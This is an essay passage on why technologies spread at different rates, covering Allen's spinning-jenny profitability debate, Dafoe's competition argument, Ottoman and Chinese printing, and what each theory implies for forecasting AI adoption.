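In England this was 6¼ pence times 66.7 days, less 84 pence for repairs, or about 333 pence a year on a machine costing 840 pence. In France it was about 320 sous a year on a machine costing 2,800 sous.

| | England | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinner's wage for a full day | 6¼ pence | 9 sous | half a male labourer's wage (assumed) |
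| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous | inferred from the relative price of capital |
| Price in days of a spinner's wages | 134 | 311 | |
| Yearly saving after repairs | 333 pence | 320 sous | |
| Return, central case | 38% | 2.5% | −5.2% |
| Highest return under other assumptions | 59% | 15.3% | 7.3% |

Other investments yielded about 15 percent, so the jenny was a very good purchase in England and a poor one in France. Allen stresses that the Indian figures are conjectures, because he had no data on jenny prices or women's wages in India.

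Allen uses the same result to explain invention. Hargreaves took about three years to perfect the jenny, with support from a local cloth merchant, and Allen puts the whole cost at under £500. Nobody had reason to spend that in a country where the finished machine would lose money. He applies the same reasoning to steam engines, which replaced labour with coal. Allen also reverses the cultural explanation, arguing that the English interest in mechanical things was itself a result of the profits from replacing labour with machines.

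### Was the jenny really unprofitable in France?

Allen's calculation assumes that a spinner who bought a jenny would spin the same amount of yarn in a third as many days. *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution* (Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese, 2011) calls this implausible. If she kept working 100 days and spun 300 pounds instead of 100, the jenny would have been profitable in France too. Allen's *The Spinning Jenny* (2011) replies that it would still have been much more profitable in England.

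Allen later accepted that rising output was the more realistic assumption. *Spinning their Wheels* (Allen 2018) says that a reworked model still favours England once it includes the other steps in making yarn. By his figures, cleaning, carding and reeling a pound of cotton by hand took slightly longer than spinning it, so a machine that triples the speed of spinning raises the output of the whole process by only about half. The correction is sensible, but the result now depends on how much time women spent carding, which makes it less secure than the original figures of 38 percent against 2.5 percent suggested.

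The timing is also a problem for Allen's explanation. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese, in *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine*, calculate from Allen's own price series that the jenny would have been profitable in England from about 1650, more than a century before Hargreaves invented it. They think demand explains the date better. Because the jenny had a fixed price, it was profitable only if its owner sold enough yarn, which they put at a minimum of about 32 pounds in weight a year in England and 74 in France. They estimate that in 1766–67 the average English spinner sold 74 pounds and the average French spinner 24. They attribute the gap to incomes. In England, 51 percent of people could afford more than a respectable minimum of food, clothing and rent, compared with 22 percent in France.

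These sales figures are uncertain because they come from dividing cotton imports by an assumed number of spinners. They also don't show that prices were unimportant, since an English spinner facing French prices would have just broken even. Demand is an incentive too, so this disagreement is mostly among people who explain adoption by profit.

Humphries and Schneider pose a more fundamental challenge in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*. They collected payments from merchants' books, farm accounts, poor-relief records and spinning schools, and found that hand spinners earned very little and that their pay did not rise much before the new machines appeared. Allen objects that the records seldom show how many hours a woman worked, and that the schools and charities employed learners and the least productive women. Daily earnings in the 1750s ranged from 0.2 pence to 16 pence, which does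 suggest that hours varied widely.

Humphries and Schneider's *Losing the Thread* adds more than 1,500 observations and replies that hours hardly matter. Merchants paid by the pound of yarn, so a merchant trying to cut costs would look at the rate per pound, and that rate did not rise in a way that would explain the jenny. The paper also notes that Allen dropped an earlier figure of 12 pence a day for the early 1770s. That figure had given his wage series a peak just when the great spinning inventions appeared.

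The argument over hours matters less to the jenny calculation than either side suggests. In Allen's original formula, the saving before repairs is two-thirds of what a woman earned from spinning in a year, whether she worked a few well-paid hours or many badly paid ones. So low hourly pay doesn't by itself make the jenny unprofitable in England. But Humphries and Schneider do undermine the claim that rising wages explain why someone invented the jenny in the 1760s.

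The comparison with France depends on what French spinners earned, and evidence of that is still scarce. Allen uses wages that the English writer Arthur Young reported in the late 1780s for women spinning wool, and he halves the prices of larger jennies. Economists have since compared English counties that had different wages. For now, Allen's explanation is plausible for where the jenny spread but weak for when it appeared.

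### Mokyr's reply on the direction and quality of invention

Mokyr objects, most fully in his book *The Enlightened Economy*, that high wages can't explain what inventors worked on or how good their inventions were. Employers gain from cutting any cost, including materials, fuel and time. A high daily wage may also mean that workers get more done, in which case labour isn't expensive per unit of output. Many important inventions of the period didn't mainly save labour. Chlorine meant that bleachers no longer had to leave cloth out in fields for months, and vaccination prevented smallpox.

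The historian Christine MacLeod found that fewer than one in twenty English patentees in this period gave saving labour as their aim. This is weaker evidence against Allen than it seems, because officials had penalised applications for machines that would put people out of work, which gave inventors a reason to describe their machines in other terms.

Mokyr's point about quality is harder to answer. Wanting a cheaper way to pump water doesn't give anyone the skill to make an efficient steam engine. James Watt's engine needed a cylinder that fitted its piston closely, which he got only after the ironmaster John Wilkinson developed a more accurate way of boring iron. The jenny suits Allen's argument partly because it needed so little new knowledge. Hargreaves was illiterate, and his machine copied the movements of a woman at a spinning wheel. Allen is right that this history fits badly with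 a theory about enlightened gentlemen and scientists. But the jenny was one of the simplest machines of the Industrial Revolution, so a theory that explains it may not extend to the steam engine.

Mokyr's objection is weaker when applied to the spread of a machine that already exists. A French spinner in 1775 could adopt the jenny without inventing anything, though it had to pay for itself and she perhaps needed someone who could mend it.

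### North, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson: who can take the gains or stop the machine

North starts from the problem that a ruler strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. People invest less if they expect the king to seize their profits, and they have little reason to trust his promise not to if nobody can hold him to it. *Constitutions and Commitment*, North's 1989 article with the political scientist Barry Weingast, argues that England solved this problem in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced the king and gained lasting control over taxes. Judges also became harder for the Crown to dismiss.

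North and Weingast's main evidence is that people became far more willing to lend to the government. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent by the late 1730s. They think the same security encouraged private investment.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's 2005 article *The Rise of Europe* adds an explanation of why some countries got such rules. Atlantic trade enriched merchants in England and the Netherlands, where rulers were already fairly weak, and these merchants used their money to demand more limits on royal power. In Spain and Portugal, the monarchy controlled the trade and took much of the gain, so the trade strengthened the monarchy. This also explains why the first countries with American colonies weren't the first to industrialise, which Pomeranz's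 ghost acres don't explain.

Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 article *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* also offers a theory of why rulers deliberately block new technology. People who lose income to a technology can often be compensated, at least in principle. A ruler who expects to lose power is harder to compensate, because whoever replaces him can't reliably promise to pay him afterwards. A ruler with no serious rivals has little to fear from new technology, and one with many strong rivals can't risk falling behind them. Rulers in between, who are secure for now but might lose power in a large social change, have the most reason to block it.

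Acemoglu and Robinson describe how the emperors of Austria and Russia resisted railways and factories in the early nineteenth century, partly because they feared a concentrated working class and revolution. Economists have similarly argued that the Ottomans restricted printing because it threatened the religious authorities who gave the sultan legitimacy. A foreign military threat can make a ruler more willing to accept new technology, since he may lose his throne if his country stays backward.

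Allen treats the jenny as a case against the property-rights theory. Neighbours broke into Hargreaves's house and smashed his machine and much of his furniture, and a mob attacked his next workshop. Hargreaves patented the jenny, but his lawyer advised him in 1770 that he couldn't enforce the patent because he had already sold some of the machines. English law gave him very little protection, and the jenny spread anyway. The French government promoted the machine, but it didn't catch on among cottage spinners there. The economic historian Gregory Clark has found that returns on English land hardly changed during the political upheavals of the seventeenth century, which suggests that private property was already fairly secure before 1688, even though lending to the king had been risky.

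These objections count strongly against the view that 1688 set off the Industrial Revolution, but much less against the theory of blocking. Hargreaves's neighbours wanted to stop the jenny and couldn't, and Parliament never banned it for them. The French example shows only that a government can't easily make people use a machine that loses money, not what a hostile government could have done to a profitable one.

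The theory of blocking has its own weakness, which is that it is easy to apply after the event. If a ruler allowed railways, we can say he felt secure or faced strong rivals, and if he banned them, we can say his position was somewhere between the two. To test the theory, someone would have to judge how secure rulers were without knowing what they decided.

### What each explanation tells a forecaster to measure

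If wages doubled in a poor country, Allen's reasoning implies that employers should begin to buy machines that weren't profitable before. Improving a machine has a similar effect. By 1850 the mule, a descendant of the jenny, was profitable in many countries where the jenny had not been. Pomeranz would ask whether the country could get enough fuel to run the machines in large numbers, and Acemoglu and Robinson would ask whether anyone with power stood to lose. Adoption that depends on prices can spread gradually from firm to firm, but a ban or its repeal can change adoption abruptly. A fuel shortage may not affect the first adopters and may still keep intensity of use low for decades.

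For AI, the nearest equivalents of coal are electricity and advanced chips. Following Pomeranz, a forecaster should measure how quickly suppliers could produce more of them and how hard they would be to replace. Their share of current spending is a poor guide, as his example of the Martians shows. The forecaster should also count capacity abroad, since people can use a model that runs in a foreign data centre, much as Britain used land in America. A country that relies on foreign data centres needs a reliable connection and a supplier that is willing and allowed to sell to it.

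To apply Allen's approach, a forecaster would need data on particular tasks. They would compare the full cost of using AI for a task, including setting up the system and checking its work, with what local workers earn for it. A subscription at the same price everywhere costs many more days' wages in a poor country, as the jenny did in France. They would also need to know how often the task is done, because a firm that does it twice a year may never recover the setup cost. Finally, they would need to time the steps before and after the one that AI speeds up. If checking a report takes as long as writing it used to, a model that writes it in seconds may save very little time.

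A forecaster applying the theory of blocking would identify the people who stand to lose income or power, and check whether they control a licence, a budget or a censor's office. Doctors who write their profession's licensing rules can keep a cheap diagnostic system out of hospitals, while translators with no such control can do little about cheap translation. General scores for property rights or the rule of law would not show this difference. Better evidence would be which earlier technologies each group tried to stop, and how long it succeeded.

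## The argument that competition overrides culture

Acemoglu and Robinson noted that a ruler who fears his neighbours is more willing to accept a technology he dislikes. Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks this competitive pressure explains the long-run direction of technology. He set out the theory in a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*, and explained it again in February 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

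Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Between the 1960s and 1980s, some of its supporters wrote as if technology had a will of its own. Critics replied that a new technology only opens a door, and people choose whether to go through it. Dafoe agrees that technology only opens the door, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

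Suppose five countries learn of a new technology and four ignore it. If the fifth becomes richer or stronger by using it, it can take markets or territory from the others until they adopt the technology or lose the means to resist. Eventually most people live in societies that use the technology, even if most never wanted it. Competition between firms can produce the same result when those that use the technology undersell those that don't. In this view, culture affects how and when a society adopts a powerful technology, but not whether it does in the end.

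Countries seldom wait to lose a war before they adapt. Their leaders imagine a war they might lose and prepare for it, which Dafoe calls vicarious selection. He compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one plane after another. Including vicarious selection makes the theory more realistic, since states rarely disappear. But Dafoe acknowledges that it also makes the theory harder to test, because a minister who fears the neighbours and one who simply admires military greatness may buy the same guns.

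### When the argument should hold

Dafoe's most important condition is the scale of analysis. A group can build whatever it likes for a while, but to spread its way of life it needs money and has to survive competition with its neighbours. Ideas may therefore determine what happens in one town over ten years, even if competition prevails across a continent over three centuries.

The strength of rivalry also matters. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, though warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics.

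Finally, the technology must give a large advantage. General purpose technologies, such as steam engines, electricity and computers, have many uses and lead to further inventions. Dafoe writes in *AI Governance* (2022) that many of these are also essential to national power, and he thinks a country can hardly be a great power without mature versions of them. He expects AI to be another such technology.

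Dafoe doesn't assume that whatever succeeds under competition is good. The same chapter lists privacy, equality and sustainability among the values that global economic competition may already be eroding.

### Japan before and after Perry

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan, whose rulers turned away from a technology they already had. By 1641 the Tokugawa shoguns, the country's military rulers, had forbidden Japanese people to travel abroad and limited European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. Dafoe says they also gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country lost the technology. He exaggerates the loss, since farmers kept matchlocks to drive off boar and deer, and lords kept them in their armouries. But Japanese guns changed little over the next two centuries while European ones improved.

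In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to use when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He said he would return with more ships for an answer. In 1854 he did, and the shogun's government signed a treaty opening two ports.

Many samurai, especially in the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū, wanted to expel the foreigners. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863, and a Western fleet destroyed Chōshū's coastal guns in 1864. Both domains then bought Western weapons, and in 1868 they led the Meiji Restoration, which overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name. Within five years the new government had opened a railway and begun conscripting commoners into a modern army.

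This is good evidence for Dafoe. The men who reversed policy had been among the most hostile to foreigners, and there is little sign that they had come to like them. They still wanted an independent Japan, but refusing foreign technology had become more dangerous, and they now thought independence required Western weapons and industry.

Japan's case is less helpful for predicting timing. Its restrictions lasted more than two hundred years, partly because islands are hard to invade, as Dafoe's interviewer Rob Wiblin pointed out. Someone who understood the competition argument in 1750 could have predicted that Japan would eventually have to change, but not that it would take another century. China had a similar warning earlier, when Britain defeated it in 1842, yet in 1877 Chinese officials bought the country's first commercial railway and dismantled it. Even under a serious foreign threat,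 differences in beliefs and institutions can delay adoption by decades.

Dafoe also chose Japan because it is an unusually clear case. In most places, he says, the societies people admire and copy are often also powerful, so admiration is hard to separate from fear. His other example is British electricity. The historian Thomas Hughes says local power stations suited British ideas of democracy, and Dafoe says they lasted until the Second World War made their cost excessive. But in 1926 Parliament created the board that built the national grid, so the pressure of cost, though real, had changed policy well before that war.

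### A test across two centuries

One or two well-chosen cases can't show how often competition has this effect. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) looked for the effect in the spread of 20 technologies across nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They argue that governments usually give in to groups that a new technology would hurt and resist them only when falling behind other countries looks dangerous.

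In their model, a government chooses a level of support *s* for a technology, from 0 (blocking it) to 1 (full support). It picks the *s* that maximises

3*V*(*s*; τ) + *g*₁(*s*) + *g*₂(*s*), where τ = *p* ÷ γ

Here *g*₁ is the benefit to the technology's opponents and *g*₂ is the benefit to its supporters. As support rises, *g*₁ falls and *g*₂ rises. *V* is the expected result of disputes with other countries, and it counts three times because the government and both groups want to avoid losing. The chance of a dispute is *p*, and γ measures how unequal countries are in strength. When countries are closely matched, γ is small and τ is large, because extra technology is more likely to affect the result of a dispute and the government therefore supports it more.

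Milner and Solstad measured how concentrated power was among countries using each country's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, and energy use. When power was one standard deviation less concentrated than average, per-person use of the technologies grew by 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent. That is about 31 percent faster, a larger effect than they found for democracy or war.

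Milner and Solstad had more than 80,000 observations, but concentration has only one value a year for the whole world, so the evidence is closer to 188 data points. Anything else that changed worldwide in the same years could have produced some of the pattern. Reverse causation is also possible, because the measure of concentration includes steel production and energy use, which rise when countries adopt new technology. However, the results were similar with measures based only on military strength and population, and changes in concentration came before changes in adoption. Milner and Solstad also studied Sweden's first railways, where worry about foreign competition led politicians to change their policy.

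The study is some evidence that rivalry speeds up diffusion in general. But Milner and Solstad say they aren't trying to explain why some countries adopt faster than others. If rivalry sped up every country equally, cultural differences between countries could remain just as large.

### Rich countries that still differ

France and Germany are neighbours with similar incomes and trade in the same market. France got about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power in 2024. Germany got about 30 percent from it around 2000 and has had none since it closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

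Some of this difference comes from resources. France had little coal or oil and built most of its reactors after the 1973 oil crisis, whereas Germany had plenty of coal. But resources don't easily explain why Germany closed working reactors that it had already paid for. German opposition grew after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and the Green party, which had roots in the anti-nuclear movement, joined the national government in 1998. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's government sped up the closures, although the accident had not made German reactors any more expensive to run. France kept its reactors after the same accident, but it had invested far more in them, so some of the contrast comes from what Dafoe calls technological momentum, in which past investment makes it harder to change course.

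Germany could give up nuclear power because there are substitutes. It could burn coal, build wind and solar farms, or import electricity, including from France. Electricity is also a small part of most firms' costs, though not for makers of chemicals or aluminium. No rich country has given up electricity itself. Competition may therefore force a country to have cheap enough power while leaving it some choice about the source.

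Genetically modified crops are a similar case. American farmers have planted them widely since 1996, and modified varieties now make up more than nine-tenths of the country's maize, soybeans and cotton. Farmers in the European Union grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain and on less than 1 percent of the bloc's maize land. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban even approved crops from their fields, and more than half have done so.

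However, the EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, mostly genetically modified, to feed its animals. Banning this feed would immediately raise livestock farmers' costs, whereas a ban on planting costs crop farmers less. The main modified crops do more to reduce weeding and pest control costs than to raise harvests, and subsidies and tariffs protect European farmers. Some restrictions are also loosening. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the strict rules, partly to help European agriculture compete. The exemption doesn't cover plants with genes from unrelated species.

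Both differences probably survive because they cost little. This argument is circular if we call a loss small only because the country still puts up with it, so we need to estimate the loss separately, from costs, harvests or lost sales. The European bans on growing modified crops are also only a few decades old, and Japan's restrictions lasted much longer before they failed.

Countries can also recognise the same rivalry but respond to it differently. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that the strategies of the United States, China and the EU in their contest over advanced technology depend on each one's internal features.

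### The constructivist objection

Social constructivists disagree with Dafoe's starting assumption. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, argue that people's disagreements and decisions shape both scientific facts and machines. Different groups see different problems in the same object, and its design settles only when they stop arguing about it. In hindsight, the final design can easily look like the only possible one.

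Their best-known example is the bicycle. As the course notes *The Social Construction* summarise it, few people liked the air-filled tyre at first, because it was ugly and hard to engineer. Its inventor, John Boyd Dunlop, thought it was the best way to reduce vibration. Sport cyclists didn't mind vibration, but the tyre won them over because it was faster.

The bicycle example supports both sides. The design depended partly on what people decided a bicycle was for, not on engineering alone. But the tyre won acceptance through racing. Once speed was the goal, people had much less choice, because anyone who refused a faster tyre would lose.

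Dafoe replies that constructivists study events too closely to see the larger pattern. He compares them to scientists who explain ripples on water by wind or thrown stones, and laugh at a colleague who says the water rises when the moon is overhead. The scientists are right about the ripples but miss the tides. Similarly, wars are rare in the daily records of a workshop or a ministry but common over several centuries.

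The analogy shows that both kinds of explanation can be true, but Dafoe needs studies like Milner and Solstad's to show that competition is as regular as the moon. Scholars interested in constructivism have also noticed what constructivism leaves out. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, try to add the influence of organisations and the wider economy.

Determinism also faces a political objection. Dotson (2015) writes that scholars have long recognised its antidemocratic slant, and he studies how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable. If voters think they can't refuse a technology, they may not try. Dafoe answers that people who want to change history need to know where their effort will last and where other forces will cancel it out.

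Both explanations could be right, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. If leaders adopt a technology because they wrongly think their rivals are gaining from it, a mistaken belief is driving adoption, although it looks like competition. We can tell the difference only by checking whether the rivals gained.

### What strong selection would look like for AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, predicts that governments will face growing competitive pressure. It argues that countries relying on humans for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind those that give more power to AI.

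Even strong competitive pressure can work slowly. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) found that electricity took many decades to spread through armed forces. How fully a military used it depended on the engineers, industry and infrastructure in the civilian economy. If AI is similar, a country with a weak technology sector can't catch up just by ordering its army to use AI. But AI may spread faster than electricity did, because much of it runs on computers and networks that already exist.

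The competition argument predicts that people who would prefer not to use AI will use it anyway or lose out to those who do. Adoption alone isn't evidence of such selection, because a firm may use AI simply to save money, even if it has no competitors.

| Where to look | Strong selection | Weak selection |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in one market | Firms that use little AI lose customers or close | They keep their share of the market for years |
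| Different work in one country | Exporters and armed forces use AI much more than schools and courts do | Use depends little on exposure to rivals |
| Countries that restrict AI | Governments lift restrictions after rivals gain, even if voters still favour them | Restrictions last and cost little |
| Countries with different attitudes | Their use of AI converges, fastest where rivalry is strongest | They keep using AI differently at similar incomes and prices |

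Comparing exporters and schools within one country is especially useful because they share much the same national culture. But any difference in adoption may arise because AI is better at exporters' work. A forecaster can reduce this problem by comparing similar tasks, such as bookkeeping in an exporting firm and in a town hall.

Imports could also hide a country's reliance on a technology it restricts. A country might ban AI in its own hospitals but buy drugs that foreign firms designed with AI, much as European farmers buy genetically modified soy that they aren't allowed to grow. The country's statistics would then show little use of AI in medicine, even though its patients depended on AI.

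## Why printing spread fast in Europe and slowly elsewhere

Printing is a useful test of these explanations because Europeans, Ottomans, Chinese and Koreans all knew of it but used it very differently. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450. By 1480 more than 110 presses were running in western European towns (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, 2010). By 1500 European printers had produced some 30,000 titles in 15 to 20 million copies (Ami Ayalon, *The Arabic Print Revolution*).

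The Ottoman Empire had presses almost as early, but Muslims didn't run them. Two brothers whose Jewish family had fled Spain printed a code of Jewish law in Istanbul in December 1493. Armenians opened a press there in 1567 and Greeks in 1627. Permission to print in Ottoman Turkish, which used the Arabic script, came only in 1727, when Sultan Ahmed III granted it to Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam who served at court. Müteferrika published sixteen books in about 10,000 copies. Other printers in Istanbul added eight titles between his death in 1747 and the end of the century, and printing in Turkish became an industry only after about 1830.

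China and Korea had printing before Europe did. Chinese printers were using carved woodblocks by the late seventh or the eighth century, according to the datings Lin reports, and they had movable type four centuries before Gutenberg but seldom used it. Koreans were casting metal type by the early thirteenth century and had a phonetic alphabet by 1443. The puzzle for these two countries is why movable type never became the basis of a large private book trade.

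### The sultan's calculation

The economists Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin begin by contrasting the Ottomans' slow adoption of the printing press with their quick adoption of firearms. The Ottomans learned of firearms in the 1380s, and within a few decades the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, were using them. A general dislike of foreign inventions should have slowed the adoption of guns as well as presses.

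In the economists' model, a ruler wants as much tax revenue as he can get. He collects a share of the surplus his subjects produce, and that share is larger when they think he has a right to rule. He depends on other people for this legitimacy. Soldiers force subjects to pay, and religious scholars persuade them that paying is right, for instance by delivering the Friday sermon in the sultan's name. Ebu's-su'ud, a famous chief jurist of the sixteenth century, ruled that the tithe could be as much as half the crop, not just a tenth.

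A new technology makes the surplus larger, but it may also change the share the ruler can collect. The model combines the two effects:

revenue = β₀*S*₀ × θ × e^(γθ)

Here *S*₀ is the original surplus and β₀ is the base for the ruler's share. θ measures how productively people may use the technology, from 1 if the ruler suppresses it to a maximum of θ\* if he leaves them alone. γ is the effect on his legitimacy, which is positive for a technology that strengthens it and negative for one that weakens it. Revenue rises with θ as long as 1 + γθ is above zero, so the ruler's best policy depends on γ:

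- If γ is above −1/θ\*, he allows every use.
- If γ is between −1 and −1/θ\*, he allows uses up to θ = −1/γ and forbids the rest.
- If γ is below −1, he suppresses the technology, even though his country would be richer with it.

Suppose, as an illustration, that free use of a technology would double the surplus, so θ\* is 2. Setting the revenue under a complete ban at 100 gives these results:

| Effect on legitimacy (γ) | Revenue if use is free | Ruler's best policy | Revenue under that policy |
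|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 148 | Free use | 148 |
| −0.7 | 99 | Allow uses up to θ = 1.43 | 106 |
| −1.2 | 60 | Ban | 100 |

Coşgel and colleagues think γ was strongly negative for printing in the Arabic script. Ottoman scholars passed on knowledge face to face. A student earned the right to teach a text by reading it aloud to his teacher and showing that he understood it. Cheap books would have let people learn without the scholars, who would then have been less able to vouch for the sultan. Guns had the opposite effect. They helped the sultan win territory and made soldiers more effective at collecting taxes, a large part of their work.

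The ruler must also spend resources to enforce a restriction. A rule against a script is easier to enforce than a list of forbidden titles, because an official can see at a glance whether a book is in Arabic characters. In Europe, enforcement was difficult because a printer in trouble could move to the next state.

European kings also had less to lose from printing. The Church had been losing its power to secure or end their rule since the late thirteenth century, and universities had ended the monasteries' control over book production. In 1515 Pope Leo X forbade the printing of any book without the Church's approval, but many rulers enforced such orders laxly. The French crown cared more about the income from printing, and England had passed an act in 1484 to attract foreign printers, as Hippe (2015) recounts in *Why did the knowledge transition occur in the West*.

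*Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2011) uses a model of the ruler's legitimacy to explain why the Ottomans changed course. The ruler has two sources of legitimacy, with weights α and β. If a technology's effects on them are γ and η, its effect on his total legitimacy is αγ + βη, and he accepts the technology if this sum is above some negative threshold. Suppose printing hurts religious scholars (γ = −2) but not provincial notables (η = 0). If the scholars' weight falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the sum rises from −1.2 to −0.4, which could now be above the threshold. The paper argues that something like this happened during the seventeenth century. A few families took over the highest religious offices, corruption damaged the scholars' reputation, and the sultans came to rely more on local notables to collect taxes and keep order.

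The terms of the 1727 permission fit the model well. The sultan let Müteferrika print dictionaries, histories and works of geography but no religious books, which is the partial restriction in the middle row of the table. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Nobody has measured γ, so the model, like Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of blocking, is easy to apply after the event. The contrast with guns also fits Dafoe's competition argument, since a sultan would have lost wars without cannon but lost nothing that he could see by going without printers. Coşgel and colleagues suggest that the sultans feared something like the Reformation, but Luther's protest came in 1517, more than sixty years after Europeans began printing.

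### Did the sultans ban printing?

The model explains an Ottoman ban on printing that may never have existed. In the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II forbade printing in Arabic characters in 1485 and his son Selim I renewed the order in 1515, on pain of death. Nobody has found a copy of either decree. In 1916 a Turkish scholar, Efdaleddin Tekiner, pointed out that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so the writer who had cited the 1485 decree in 1911 couldn't have seen it there. Ayalon reports that the Tunisian historian Wahid Gdoura traced the story to André Thevet, a sixteenth-century French traveller who was apparently repeating rumours.

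In *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, Titleman judges that the historian Kathryn Schwartz's 2017 article, *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, proved that many claims that sultans, scribes and Muslims generally were hostile to print are unfounded. He adds one piece of evidence for such hostility, a mock funeral that people staged for the scribes' pens and inkwells some time after Müteferrika.

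Coşgel and colleagues concede that the decree is doubtful, but say the absence of printed books shows there was a ban. This is a poor inference, because there would also be no printed books if nobody had wanted to print any. They have better evidence in the 1727 permission, which sounds like the end of a prohibition because it says that printing will be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again.

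Other evidence makes a strict ban unlikely. In 1706 a Christian deacon in Aleppo, an Ottoman city, printed a psalter in Arabic type, two decades before the sultan permitted anyone to do so. Müteferrika printed a map of the Sea of Marmara in 1719. According to the historian Orlin Sabev's *Formation of Ottoman Print Culture (1726-1746)*, Müteferrika told the grand vizier in his application that he had been trying to print for eight years, and he enclosed sample pages. He probably would not have volunteered this if printing carried the death penalty.

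Religious scholars as a group didn't oppose him either. The empire's chief jurist issued an opinion in favour of printing, four former senior religious officials proofread the books, and religious officials were among the buyers. But Ayalon mentions research in which Guy Burak argues that scholars in the official hierarchy did object. Most likely, a Muslim printer needed the sultan's permission, as printers did in much of Europe, and for a long time hardly anyone asked for it.

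The near-silence of Ottoman writers on printing supports this. The seventeenth-century historian Ibrahim Peçevi noted that Europeans could print a thousand copies more easily than a scribe could copy one, but he didn't recommend that the Ottomans do the same. The model doesn't require a formal decree, because printers may have expected a refusal. But it requires rulers who saw that printing could be profitable and gave up that profit, and there is little sign that any sultan before Ahmed III considered printing at all.

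### Who would have bought the books?

Ayalon stresses that printing did not take off after the sultan lifted the ban, which suggests that the ban was not the main obstacle. After 1727 Istanbul had official approval, a working press and an eager printer, yet it produced only 24 titles in the next seven decades.

Müteferrika had sold about 70 percent of the books he printed by the time he died, though older histories called his press a commercial fiasco. Sabev found the inventory of his estate, which lists 2,981 unsold copies. Only one copy remained of his first book, an Arabic–Turkish dictionary with a run of 500. His last, a Persian–Turkish dictionary of 1742, left 409 copies, probably about four-fifths of the run. Sabev considers the overall sales satisfactory and points out that many early European presses failed after one or two books.

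Still, these sales took up to eighteen years and reached a small public. Sabev searched Istanbul's estate inventories for members of the tax-exempt ruling class who died between 1724 and 1748 owning more than three books. He found 335, and only sixteen of the inventories he looked at contained any of Müteferrika's editions. Many records have disappeared and the law didn't require an inventory for every estate, so there were certainly more readers. But even in the 1840s and 1850s, Istanbul booksellers who ordered popular poetry or textbooks usually had only 1,200 copies printed.

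Müteferrika's books also cost more than manuscripts, and he sometimes had to halve his prices. The Arabic script was part of the trouble. Most of its letters join their neighbours and change shape according to their place in the word, so a printer needs many more pieces of type than for Latin letters, and the pieces have to meet exactly. In Müteferrika's books the joins sometimes failed, more often as the type wore out. The Medici Press in Italy had the same difficulty in the 1590s with Arabic books meant for Middle Eastern buyers. A later inventory still listed 1,967 copies of its Euclid in stock.

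European printers had a much better market than printers elsewhere. Paper had become far cheaper in the first half of the fifteenth century, and German scribes had been producing more manuscripts each year for almost a century before Gutenberg. Hippe writes that the Church was Gutenberg's first customer, followed by universities and then by private readers. *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550*, which the blog Marginal Revolution posted in 2025, describes how printers found new buyers among poorer and less educated people by turning to shorter and simpler books. They also tended to print different titles and trade them with one another, so a printer in a small town could sell well beyond it.

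Weak demand doesn't fully explain the Ottoman delay. Ayalon notes that most Europeans were also poor and illiterate in 1450. Historians put Ottoman literacy at only 2 or 3 percent around 1800, against 10 to 30 percent in sixteenth-century western Europe, but printing may have caused part of that gap. The restrictions also reduced demand directly, because most of the books in the Istanbul inventories were religious and Müteferrika wasn't allowed to print religious books.

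The ban on Islamic subjects ended in 1802, but output didn't surge until the 1830s, by which time the state was ordering schoolbooks and an official newspaper. Only 22 percent of the 278 books that six new presses published in the decade after 1831 were religious. Demand from the state seems to have mattered more than the end of the ban.

### Why Chinese printers preferred wood

Chinese printers' slow adoption of movable type is easier to explain, because they had a good alternative in woodblock printing. A copyist wrote out a page on thin paper, and a carver pasted it face down on a wooden block and cut around the characters, which showed through in reverse. The printer then inked the block, laid a sheet on it and smoothed the sheet with a brush. He needed no press and could make 2,000 copies a day, according to *Early printing in Asia* (2020).

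Luis Angeles (2016), in *The great divergence and the economics of printing*, argues that commercial printers in China were right to choose woodblocks over movable type because of the Chinese writing system. It has some forty thousand characters, according to the University of Oxford's *Movable type*, though a printer could manage with far fewer.

The logic is easiest to see with invented numbers. Say a craftsman earns one coin a day, and carving a page takes three days. Making type costs one day's work and one coin's worth of metal for each different character, counting all the duplicates. An alphabet needs 100 different pieces, and a worker can set a page and put the pieces away again in one day. Chinese needs 10,000, and setting a page takes two days because the worker has to find each character among thousands. If paper and presswork cost the same either way, type becomes cheaper than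 blocks after this many pages:

pages = characters × (wage + metal) ÷ [wage × (days to carve a page − days to set it)]

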